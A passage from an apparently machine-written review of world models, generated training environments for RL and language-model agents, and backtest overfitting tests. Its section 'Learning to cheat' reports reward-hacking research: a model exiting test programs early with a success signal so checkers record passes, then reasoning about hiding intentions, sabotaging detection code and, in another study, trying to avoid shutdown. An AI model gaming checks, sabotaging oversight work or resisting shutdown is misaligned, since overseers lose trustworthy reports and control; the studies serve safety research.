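Each policy was trained and tested on one unchanging task, so the generated data did harm even without a regime shift. The policies failed to learn because the model hid real rewards, not because they exploited it to obtain rewards that did not exist. A developer who had tested MBPO only on Gym would have seen no sign of the problem.

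### Situations that the records barely cover

A model can be accurate on nearly all its data and still mislead the policy, because the data comes from the policy's past behavior. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates this *out-of-trajectory* problem with a small example. One action leads the agent by stages to a region where it earns 1 at every step, and a second leads to a region where every reward is negative. The current policy almost never takes the second action, so the model has almost no data from the bad region and predicts a reward of 20 there. The best policy according to the model therefore takes the second action every time.

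A model's average error barely reflects a large error in a rarely visited region. If the true reward is −1 and one step in 100,000 falls in the bad region, an error of 21 there adds only about 0.0002 to the average. Once the policy changes, however, only the error in that region matters.

A second example from Delgrange and colleagues shows that the model's compressed description of the world can cause similar trouble. Suppose the model treats two situations as identical because the current policy earns about the same in both. In the common one, which occurs 99% of the time, a new action earns 2. In the rare one it costs 200. An agent that tries the action once in every thousand attempts will meet the bonus about once per thousand attempts and the penalty about once per hundred thousand. It may well decide to take the action always, and its average reward will be

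0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02

Their remedy is to change the policy slowly. Each update can multiply an action's probability by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action that the policy takes 0.1% of the time can rise to only 0.12% after one update, and needs 35 updates to pass 50%. During those updates the agent visits the bad region gradually more often, so the model can learn the true rewards there.

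Delgrange and colleagues prove that updates of this kind improve the policy if the model's errors are small in the situations the current policy visits. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or outperformed standard methods such as PPO. The proof does not extend to a regime shift, which can make the model wrong in the situations the policy visits most.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Slow updates help when the agent can keep collecting data. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy has to learn from a fixed set of records, so no new data can correct the model's errors. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train the policy to avoid situations where the model's predictions are uncertain.

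MOPO trains several models on the same records and lowers the reward wherever their predictions are uncertain:

reward used in training = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. In a simplified example, three models predict rewards of 20, 6 and −5 in the region that the records barely cover. Their average is 7 and their standard deviation is about 10, so with λ = 1 the training reward is about −3. In the familiar region, all three predict about 1 and the penalty is close to zero, so the policy stays there. MOReL instead ends the imagined episode with a large penalty if the models disagree by more than a set amount.

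The penalty works only if uncertainty is a good guide to error. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two related methods on humanoid-stand. M2AC discards the more uncertain half of the generated steps and penalises the rest, while MACURA can reject every generated step if the models disagree too much. Neither method outperformed a random policy until the researchers repaired the world model. The original model's predicted rewards were already too low, and a penalty could only lower them further. These results come from a single task, and the researchers did not tune either method exhaustively.

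Anya Sims and colleagues raised a different objection in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave existing offline methods a perfect model of the environment, which should have been the best case, and the methods failed completely.

The short rollouts explain this. For example, in a corridor where the records cover positions 1 to 10 and each rollout lasts five steps, the agent can reach position 15 only on the last step of a rollout. Training uses the estimated value of position 15 to update the value of position 14, but no rollout continues from 15, so nothing corrects that estimate. If it is too high, the error passes back to earlier positions, and the policy learns to head for the farthest position it can reach.

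An uncertainty penalty cannot prevent this when the model is perfect, because there is no uncertainty to penalise. Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalties had worked partly by accident, since an imperfect model's uncertainty also tends to be high far from the recorded data. They instead train several value estimates and use the lowest, so that the policy avoids places where the estimates disagree. A more accurate world model will not necessarily produce a better policy.

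These penalties also give little protection against a regime shift. In the trading example, models fitted to different resamples of the same 250 days would all favor betting on repetition, and they would still agree after p had fallen to 0.4. Disagreement between models can show that an action is missing from the records, but not that its results have changed since the records were collected.

### Claims of better performance in new conditions

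Some studies nevertheless report that learned models help policies cope with conditions outside their training data. These results are evidence for the model only if the policies being compared trained on equally varied experience. If a robot that practised in fifty generated kitchens beats one that practised in a single real kitchen, the advantage may come from the number of kitchens.

This problem affects the large gains that *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports for a simulated robot arm. The researchers built 80 scenes in the physics simulator ManiSkill by combining 20 objects, two containers and two tables, and recorded more than 300,000 movements in four tasks, such as pushing an object or placing it in a container. They trained a world model on recordings from 80% of the scenes. The policies first imitated recorded movements, then practised by reinforcement learning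 in either ManiSkill or the world model.

The table gives the average success rate, in percent, across the four tasks. All the tests took place in ManiSkill. OpenVLA is a large model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements.

| Training | Small network, familiar scenes | Small network, new scenes | OpenVLA, familiar scenes | OpenVLA, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.5 | 9.4 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
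| Then practice in ManiSkill | 83.8 | 26.5 | 93.0 | 57.2 |
| Then practice in the world model | 84.7 | 71.2 | 95.0 | 87.4 |

Tang and colleagues report a 37.5% improvement in new scenes, which matches the average difference between the last two rows in percentage points. They attribute the gain to the fact that the policy trained in ManiSkill practised in only one scene, while the policy trained in the world model also practised in a series of others. ManiSkill could have supplied those scenes too, since the world model's recordings came from there. Testing a policy that practised in all of them in ManiSkill would show whether the world model adds anything beyond variety.

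The rewards also differed. ManiSkill used hand-written rules, while the world model generated a picture of the finished task and rewarded the policy for getting closer to it. In a smaller experiment, one policy learned two tasks at once. Practice in ManiSkill cut its success at moving objects to a target from 78% to 63%, while practice in the world model raised it to 85%. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the hand-written rewards for the two tasks. A better reward may therefore explain part of the gain in new scenes.

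It is also unclear how new those scenes were. The main description mentions unseen objects, but the supplement describes new pairings of familiar objects and containers, such as a lemon in a bowl after training with a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl. Under either description, the robot, tasks and physics stay the same. The results are good evidence that a learned model can supply useful variety, but not that its variety is better than a simulator's.

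In *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, Güzel, Bogunovic and Parker-Holder (2025) enlarge a fixed set of image-based recordings in two steps. They first *augment* the recordings, altering them to make them more diverse. They then train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, and use it to generate more examples in a compressed form. They report much better generalisation and a smaller generalisation gap on Procgen games and a set of visual control tasks, without changing the learning algorithm.

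People choose the alterations in the first step, so that step can add knowledge that the recordings lack. For example, a developer who knows that background colour doesn't affect the correct action can recolour the background to teach the policy to ignore it. The diffusion model then learns from the augmented recordings. Measuring what the generator adds therefore requires comparing the full method with a policy trained on the augmented recordings alone. A comparison with a policy trained on the original recordings would also include the effect of the developer's alterations.

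Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), another team with the same lead researcher, went further in *Imagined Autocurricula* and trained agents only inside a world model. They fitted the model to recordings of expert, mediocre and random play in seven Procgen games. They warn that training can be ineffective if it simply generates data from such a model. Their method therefore applies prioritised level replay to imagined episodes of random length, using recorded states as starting points in place of levels.

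Güzel and colleagues report that the resulting agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained with earlier methods. The replay favours starting states from which episodes earned more reward than predicted. A model error that creates a false reward could also push an episode above its prediction, so the method could direct the agent towards the errors it should avoid. The success on unseen levels suggests that this did not ruin the training. Those levels belong to the same games as the recordings, so the test stays within one regime.

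*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test under changed conditions. It compares three policies for a simulated robot arm, each trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task, so none had more varied data than the others. In the test, the researchers moved an object mid-task to a place outside the area the demonstrations covered.

Their method, Dream Diffusion Policy, trains a policy and a world model together. While the robot works, the world model predicts what it should observe next. If the real observation differs by more than a set amount, the robot does the following:

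1. It waits for the object to stop moving and measures how far it has moved.
2. It shifts its arm by the same distance and direction.
3. It stops using the camera's view to choose actions and carries on from the world model's predictions, as if the object had never moved.
4. When that part of the task is finished, it reverses the shift and checks whether reality matches the predictions again.

The table shows average success across ten tasks after the object moved. In the last column, all three policies could track the object and shift the arm, but only Dream Diffusion Policy continued from imagined observations.

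| Policy | No special response | With tracking |
|---|---|---|
| FlowPolicy | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| DP3 | 0.8% | 23.9% |
| Dream Diffusion Policy | 1.3% | 73.8% |

The policy trained alongside a world model succeeded only 1.3% of the time without the special response, so the training by itself did almost nothing for robustness. The gain came from using the world model while the robot was working, and is therefore not evidence that training on generated data prepares a policy for new conditions.

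Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot arm with three tasks, including pouring tea and stacking blocks. The policies had learned from real demonstrations, not in simulation. With tracking, Dream Diffusion Policy succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and DP3 in one. Thirty trials is a small sample, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The method suits this change because the old movement is still correct once the arm has shifted. If a cup moves 20 centimetres to the left, the robot can shift its arm by the same distance and pour as before. But if someone replaces the cup with a much smaller one, the same pour may overflow, and the world model will still predict the old cup.

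## Controlled experiments: language-model agents trained in generated environments

Language-model agents read text, such as a web page or the output of a command, then choose a link to click, a form to fill in or another command to run. Since the agent only needs text, a developer can use another language model to generate the environment, and the agent can practice without damaging real websites.

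One way to generate an environment is to have a language model write a program, such as a small online shop with pages, a product database and a list of tasks. Each task comes with a *checker*, a piece of code that tests whether the agent has succeeded. For the task "order two blue mugs", the checker searches the database for an order of two blue mugs. The program runs like ordinary software, so a mug the agent puts in the basket stays there. But generated programs have bugs. If the checkout button is missing, the task is impossible. If the checker only tests whether an order contains a blue mug, it also rewards an agent that orders only one.

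The alternative is to have the language model simulate the environment, writing the result of each action and usually deciding whether the task is complete. This works for any action, including ones no programmer anticipated. But no database records what is in the basket, so the model may lose track of the mug or reward an order the agent never placed.

### Generated websites with broken tasks

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated websites are broken. A language model created 500 sites in six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks in total. The average site had 12.4 defects, and more than half of the tasks were impossible to complete.

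Their repair process works as follows:

1. Convert each site into a list of pages, links, database records, tasks and actions that change stored data.
2. Use ordinary code to find dead links and invalid database fields, and language models to find missing controls, implausible content, contradictions between pages and impossible tasks.
3. Repair the most serious defects first, then recheck the parts of the site that the repair affected.
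4. Continue until no serious defect remains, looking for a sequence of actions that completes each task.

When the agent practises on a repaired site, ordinary code handles most clicks. If an action changes stored data, such as placing an order, a language model proposes how to update the database. The program accepts the update only if it obeys fixed rules, such as limits on which fields that action may alter.

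| | Raw sites | Simple rule checks only | Full repair process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per site | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Tasks that can be completed | 48.6% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
| Success rate of human testers | 36.9% | 27.2% | 91.4% |
| Data changes that broke the site's rules | 18.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Simple checks removed about a fifth of the defects, but human testers then succeeded less often, so the number of defects is a poor guide to whether a site is usable. To find which defects matter for training, Zhang and colleagues put them back into repaired sites one type at a time. Content errors, such as placeholder text, were the most common type in the raw sites but often did little harm. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms did the most harm, because they can make a task impossible, and an agent that does everything right then gets the same reward as one that clicks at random.

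A language model that simulated every click matched the reference behaviour 97.1% of the time and used about 22,400 tokens (short pieces of text) per episode. Calling the model only when stored data changed, and checking the changes it proposed, reduced this to 3,900 tokens and still matched the reference 96.3% of the time. Without the checks, the simulation used 3,600 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 88.2%.

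Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy on the sites and tested it, without further training, on three outside benchmarks. WebArena contains working copies of sites such as forums and shops, WebShop is a simulated shop with over a million products, and MiniWoB++ is a set of browser-control tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
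| Raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward for finishing the task | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

In this transfer test, policies trained on the repaired sites did better than those trained on the raw ones. On WebArena, the difference between the first two rows is about as large as the margin of error on each figure, so the evidence for repair alone comes mainly from the other two benchmarks. These policies were networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, not language models. A language model has already learned a good deal about how websites work, so broken practice sites might affect it differently.

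The progress rewards came from the database. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge progress from the page, but it gave too much credit when the page looked right and the stored data was wrong.

### Language models that play the environment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can simulate text environments. They fine-tuned two small models on recordings of OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as the agent. The environments included household tasks (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In ALFWorld, the best model prompted with three examples and no fine-tuning exactly predicted the next observation 77% of the time. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters did so 99.9% of the time.

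They also tested whether whole sequences of actions carried over, by having seven agents attempt tasks inside the world model and then replaying their actions in the real environment. The table averages results across the seven agents, using the 7-billion-parameter world model.

| Environment | Next observation exactly right | Success when acting in the real environment | Success when replaying actions from the world model |
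|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

The exact-match figures understate the world model's usefulness. If every inexact prediction in WebShop ruined the attempt, only about 10% of ten-step attempts could succeed. But the replayed actions succeeded two-thirds as often as actions chosen in the real environment. Many inexact predictions must therefore have been harmless, such as those that stated the same fact in different words.

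The world model was less reliable for some agents than for others. In TextWorld, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every attempt inside the world model. When the researchers replayed the actions in the real game, GPT-4o's still worked 97% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini's worked only 69% of the time and Gemini's 76%. All the recordings used to build the world model came from GPT-4o, but it was also reliable for some other agents. The actions of GPT-5 and two others worked every time in the real game.

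Li and colleagues conclude that the benefits of a world model depend critically on how much behaviour its training data covers. For this reason they kept failed attempts in the data, to guard against the out-of-trajectory problem that Delgrange and colleagues described for control policies. A world model trained only on recordings of an expert who always opens the right drawer would have no data on what the other drawers contain, and a beginner will often open those.

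A wrong guess about the reward can change what the agent does next. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu et al., 2026) gives an example from the text adventure Detective, in which a language model played both the agent and the game. The agent, standing in a closet, tried to dance. The generated reply was that it could not dance there, followed by a notice that its score had gone up by ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried singing.

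In another generated episode, the world model described a pistol on the floor and then, in the same description, wrote the agent's next move, which was to take the pistol. Gou and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common such errors are.

They did measure how training with a world model affected the final scores. In their method, a language model attempts a game several times with a record of its earlier attempts in the prompt, and is then trained to make similar decisions without that record. The training examples can be single decisions from recorded situations, which need no world model, or short sequences in which the world model generates what happens between decisions.

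Averaged over five games, the untrained model scored 22.1 out of 100. Training on single decisions raised the score to 49.8, while training on pairs of decisions with one generated observation between them raised it only to 40.1. In Detective, the untrained model scored 31.3. It scored 82.9 after training on single decisions, 71.8 after training on pairs, and only 42.7 after training on sequences of up to 100 decisions. In one game, Acorncourt, pairs gave a higher score than single decisions, 53.6 against 34.9. The world model therefore usually made the training examples worse.

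### DreamGym

A language model that plays the environment can still be a good training ground when its predictions draw on enough real records. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built a system called DreamGym around this idea. It has three parts:

- An *experience model*, based on a language model with 8 billion parameters, reasons about the agent's action in words before it writes the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
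- A *replay buffer* stores past experience, starting with real recordings. The experience model looks up similar cases there before each prediction, which reduces invented details.
- A *task generator* finds tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and writes harder variations of them. Like WEDGE, it favours tasks that the agent completes about half the time.

The reasoning and the new tasks both improved performance. On WebShop, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% without the reasoning and to 57.3% without the task generator.

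The table shows success rates in percent on the real benchmarks, averaged over three language models. The last three rows all use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| Practice in the real environment (80,000 steps) | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
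| Practice in DreamGym | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| Practice in DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

On WebShop, agents trained in DreamGym did nearly as well as agents trained in the real environment, and adding a short period of real-environment training gave the best result. On ALFWorld, training in DreamGym alone did no better than imitation learning.

The WebArena gain is less impressive than it looks, because the test has 165 tasks and the two middle rows differ by about nine. Practice on the real websites was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four copies of them at once and the benchmark's checker sometimes misjudged attempts. Chen and colleagues write that DreamGym's agents exceed 30% on WebArena, but their results table has no WebArena figure above 14.5% for any version.

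DreamGym is listed as using no real data, but this refers only to the agent's own practice. Its experience model learned from 3,600 recorded attempts in WebShop, 5,200 in ALFWorld and 4,800 in WebArena. At roughly ten steps per attempt, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per benchmark. The saving in real data is still useful when recordings already exist, as they did for WebArena, where records of other teams' agents were public. In a separate test, the system passed 50% on WebShop with only 10,000 recorded steps.

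Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an improvement in the synthetic environment guarantees one in the real environment:

real improvement ≥ synthetic gain − update penalty − 2[ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward, ε_P is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The update penalty grows with the size of the change to the policy. The last term appears twice because the model may underestimate the old policy and overestimate the new one, which is how a reversed pair arises.

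The guarantee is hard to use in practice. If γ is 0.9, the largest reward is 1 and both errors are 1%, the last term is 3.8. But an agent that receives a single reward of 1 for finishing a task can gain at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The tight version of the simulation lemma would reduce the term to about 1.8, which is still above 1. Even with perfect rewards, the transition error would have to stay below about 0.3% in every situation.

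Chen and colleagues argue that both errors can be made very small, but their assessment of the experience model does not measure either one. They had GPT-4o rate 100 generated attempts for qualities such as consistency. The success rates on the real benchmarks are therefore much better evidence for DreamGym than the theorem is.

DreamGym's training transferred well to WebShop, where its agents did nearly as well as agents that had practised in the real environment, but the main experiments involve no change of regime. A further experiment comes closer to testing a regime shift. Agents that had practised for one of the two web benchmarks outperformed imitation-trained agents on the other, but when they moved from the web to ALFWorld's household tasks, their performance dropped sharply and DreamGym lost its advantage.

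### Which environments preserve other skills

Developers must choose an agent's training environments even when they cannot predict where it will work. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) tested which kinds of environment least harm an agent's other skills. The experiments used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid. The agent trained by reinforcement learning in one environment and then attempted tasks in the other three.

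Liu and colleagues identified two properties that seemed to matter. *State information richness* is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to put together a long plan, measured as the average number of steps per attempt, with a failed attempt counted as 50 steps. The table shows both, along with the percentage-point change in success rate after training. The last column averages the results for the other three environments.

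| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training the agent in any of the four environments made it worse at the other three. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban, which score fairly high on both properties, reduced performance elsewhere the least. Realism did not explain the pattern. The agent trained on Sokoban succeeded in SciWorld 13% of the time, compared with 10% for the agent trained on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks far more than Sokoban's box puzzles do.

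Liu and colleagues trained agents longer in SciWorld and Sokoban to test whether SciWorld had done little damage because the agent learned little there. After the gains in those environments reached 42 and 68 points, the two still ranked above WebShop and ALFWorld for performance elsewhere. But four environments are too few to separate the effects of two properties from those of other differences between the environments, and Liu and colleagues report rankings instead of correlation coefficients. ALFWorld's planning complexity is also only 1.5 steps below SciWorld's. They call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

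They then tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training attempts. In a household task, for example, the agent might read that a monitor in the room is showing a shopping page. The task, the available actions and the rewards stayed the same. They ran this in three environments, each with two versions of the starting model. In all six cases, the agent's combined success rate in the other environments was higher than without the extra text, by between 6% and 33% of its earlier value. (The paper prints gains of up to 42.5%, but three of its six percentages do not match the success rates beside them.)

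This is better evidence than the ranking, because only the text changed. But the benefit may come from learning to ignore distractions rather than from richer information in general. The extra text reduced the damage but did not remove it. In 14 of the 15 individual comparisons, the agent still did worse in the other environment than it had before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues did not run a similar test for planning complexity, because changing it would have changed the tasks.

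Two choices about the agent's training also made a large difference. One was whether it reasoned in words before acting. In one training run on ALFWorld, turning the reasoning off raised success in ALFWorld from 73% to 77% but cut success in WebShop from 15.2% to 0.8%. Testing only in ALFWorld would therefore have favored the version that almost always failed in WebShop. After one training run on WebShop, however, the agent did slightly better in other environments without the reasoning.

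The other choice was whether to train first on recordings from several environments. Doing so protected the skills that the recordings covered but hurt other skills. After training on Sokoban, for example, success in WebShop fell by 11% of its starting value with the recordings and by 56% without them. After training on WebShop, success in Sokoban, which the recordings didn't cover, fell by 36% with them and rose by 2% without them.

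For the results in the table, the agent had already seen recordings from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, so those environments were new only to the reinforcement-learning stage. Sokoban was not in the recordings, and success there fell from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%, depending on which of the other environments the agent trained in.

Training on many tasks at once gave a better result in a study of programming agents, though the improvement on new tasks was small. Gou and colleagues applied their method, without a world model, to records from 749 programming tasks. The agent's first-attempt success rate on those tasks rose from 5.3% to 51.4%. On 278 tasks with new types of problem in unfamiliar code repositories, it rose from 4.7% to 8.9%. The gain on the original tasks was more than ten times the gain on the new ones, so testing only on the original tasks would have greatly overstated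 how much the agent improved on new ones.

### Learning to cheat

When a checker has a loophole, an agent can learn to collect the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and in generated code it is the equivalent of exploiting a learned model's errors. An agent that learns to do this is likely to cheat on similar tasks later. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found that the effects can spread well beyond similar tasks.

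The researchers taught a pretrained language model about several ways to cheat, using either artificial documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks they chose from Anthropic's real training process because cheating was possible on them. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that normally means success, so the checker recorded a pass even though the tests had not run.

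The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests, in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful intentions in about half of its responses. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

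The researchers used standard safety training to teach the model to behave well in ordinary conversations. It then passed tests that resembled those conversations but continued to misbehave when acting as an agent. The tests covered only the regime used in safety training, so they could not reveal what the model would do in a different kind of task.

Three measures worked:

- Preventing the cheating in the first place also prevented its effects on other behaviour.
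- Using a wider variety of situations in the safety training reduced the misbehaviour in agent tasks.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

The success of inoculation prompting suggests that cheating spread to other conduct because the model had learned to associate it with breaking rules. A model that learns to cheat against the rules may also pick up other behaviour that its training text associates with rule-breakers. That association is weaker if the instructions permit cheating. Fixing the checker is still better where possible, because inoculation leaves an agent that has learned to cheat.

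The percentages do not estimate how often ordinary training has these effects, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats and selected vulnerable tasks. But *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) had earlier found a similar spread with a different method. Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of harmless cheating in small tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a crude scoring rule. The model then sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, although the examples contained nothing about shutdown.

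## Historical replay: backtests and tests for overfitting

Developers estimate how a trading policy would have done by running it on recorded prices, a replay known as a *backtest*. They can't generate more history when they want another test, as researchers can with levels of a game, and the record contains only one financial crisis of 2008. The recorded prices also do not react to the policy's orders, so a backtest leaves out any effect the policy would have had on the market.

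Even a long record can provide little evidence about how a policy handles rare events. Twenty years of daily prices cover about 5,000 trading days but only a few crashes, and recording prices every second would not add another crash. Developers also try many policies on the same record and keep the best one, so its score is partly luck.

### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

The usual score is the Sharpe ratio. Its full definition is the average return minus the risk-free return (what safe government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation. Analysts usually convert a daily ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by the square root of about 250. In the trading example with p = 0.6, the average daily gain is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so the annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.2. Real strategies rarely do this well. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) reports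 a ratio of 0.85 from 2017 to 2025 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. If a developer tries N such strategies, the expected ratio of the best one is roughly

E[max of N standard normal draws] / √y

*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022) explains the formula that David Bailey and colleagues used to work out how long a backtest needs to be. For 100 independent strategies, the formula gives an expected maximum of 2.51, so by luck alone the best of them is expected to show an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over one year of data, or 1 over 2.51² ≈ 6.3 years. With 1,000 strategies, a ratio of 1 is expected even over 10.5 years. Variants of the same rule tend to win and lose together, so the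 expected maximum is lower for 100 variants than for 100 unrelated strategies.

Sun and Lyuu also show the effect on an artificial price that moves at random, so no strategy can have an edge. They searched for the best rule of the form "buy on a certain day of the month and hold for a certain number of days". The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on the first 400 days and −1.02 on the next 400. Over 2,000 new random price series, its average Sharpe ratio was close to zero.

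### Splitting the record

*Walk-forward* testing keeps the data in chronological order. The developer trains on 2015 to 2018 and tests on 2019, then trains on 2015 to 2019 and tests on 2020, and so on. As in real trading, the policy trains only on data from before the period it is tested on.

*K-fold cross-validation* gets more tests out of the same record. It cuts the record into K parts and tests on each part after training on all the others, including later ones. Information from the test period can leak into the training data. Suppose each training example pairs today's prices with the return over the next 20 days. The outcome of an example dated ten days before the test period then includes the first ten days of that period. *Purging*, which Marcos López de Prado describes in his 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, deletes the training examples whose outcomes overlap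 with the test period. An *embargo* also deletes examples from just after the test period, because inputs such as a 50-day average price still contain test data.

Neither walk-forward testing nor purging corrects for the number of policies tried. If a developer runs 100 policies through the same walk-forward tests and keeps the best, the selection effect still inflates that policy's score.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

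Bailey and López de Prado proposed the *deflated Sharpe ratio* in 2014 to correct for the search. The calculation has three steps:

1. Record the number of strategies tried, N, and the variance of their Sharpe ratios, V.
2. Estimate the Sharpe ratio SR₀ that the best of them would reach by luck:

   SR₀ = √V × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72N))]

   Here z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q.
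3. Calculate how confidently the winner's ratio, SR, exceeds that threshold:

   DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR²/4) )

In the last formula, T is the number of returns, s is their skewness, k is their kurtosis (3 for a bell curve), and Φ converts the result into a probability. The ratios are per period, not per year. The denominator lowers the score of strategies that make many small gains and occasional large losses.

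For example, suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, and the ratios of all 100 vary about as much as they would by chance alone. The threshold is then about 1.13 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.79, below the usual requirement of 0.95. If the developer had tried only this strategy, its deflated Sharpe ratio would have been above 0.999.

The correction depends on counting every trial, including those the developer abandoned. It also assumes that each backtest used only information available at the time. To show this, Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 35 in the years used for selection and 52 in the held-out years, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible value.

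### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another test asks whether the way a developer chooses a winner works on data that played no part in the choice. It needs the returns of every strategy tried, over the same dates:

1. Cut the record into 16 blocks of equal length.
2. Choose eight blocks for selection and leave the other eight for testing. There are 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways to do this.
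3. For each of these splits, find the strategy that did best in the selection blocks and note its rank in the test blocks.
4. Calculate the share of splits in which that strategy ranked in the bottom half. This share is the *probability of backtest overfitting*.

If past success had no predictive value, the winning strategy would rank in the bottom half about half the time. A much lower rate means that the strategy's rank tends to persist across the record.

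But a strategy can keep its rank even when its performance falls. Gencay had a language model, GPT-4.1, write 100 strategies for trading large American shares. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in 2017–2021, with only a 1% probability of overfitting. In 2022–2025 its ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares. Most of the other candidates were losing money, so a strategy with almost no edge could still rank near the top. The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, which was low enough to be a warning.

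In a second experiment with funds that track shares, bonds, gold and other assets, the probability of overfitting was 80%. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 in the years used for selection to −0.23 afterwards.

### Passing every test before the regime changes

None of these tests can rule out failure in a new regime. In the trading example, suppose p stays at 0.6 for ten years and a developer compares betting on repetition with 99 worthless strategies. Betting on repetition is profitable in practically every walk-forward test, and purging does not change that. Its Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 is far above the luck threshold of roughly 1, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is practically 1. It also wins nearly all of the 12,870 splits, so the probability of overfitting is close to zero.

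If other traders' reactions then push p down to 0.4, as in the Lucas critique, the policy loses money even though it passed every test. Splitting the record into more blocks cannot help, because every block comes from the old regime.

With real prices, it is often unclear whether a policy failed because the regime changed or because its earlier success was luck. Gencay tested his own rule-based trading system on gold with the same instruments. It earned 34% from 2007 to 2016, a decade that included both a rising and a falling gold market. It then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while the price of gold more than tripled. There was no long list of competing systems to correct for, but the early record gave only 85% confidence that the system had any edge, so either explanation could account for the later loss.

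### Rejecting overfitted cryptocurrency agents

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, tried to use the probability of overfitting to reject bad policies before they lost money. They trained agents to trade ten cryptocurrencies on prices from February to April 2022. For each type of agent, they tried 50 combinations of training settings, estimated the probability of overfitting, and rejected the agent if that probability was 10% or more. The final test ran from May to late June 2022, when the market crashed twice.

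TD3 is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, like PPO and SAC. The combinatorial method in the table splits the data into five blocks, trains on three and validates on the other two, and repeats this for every possible choice of three blocks.

| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
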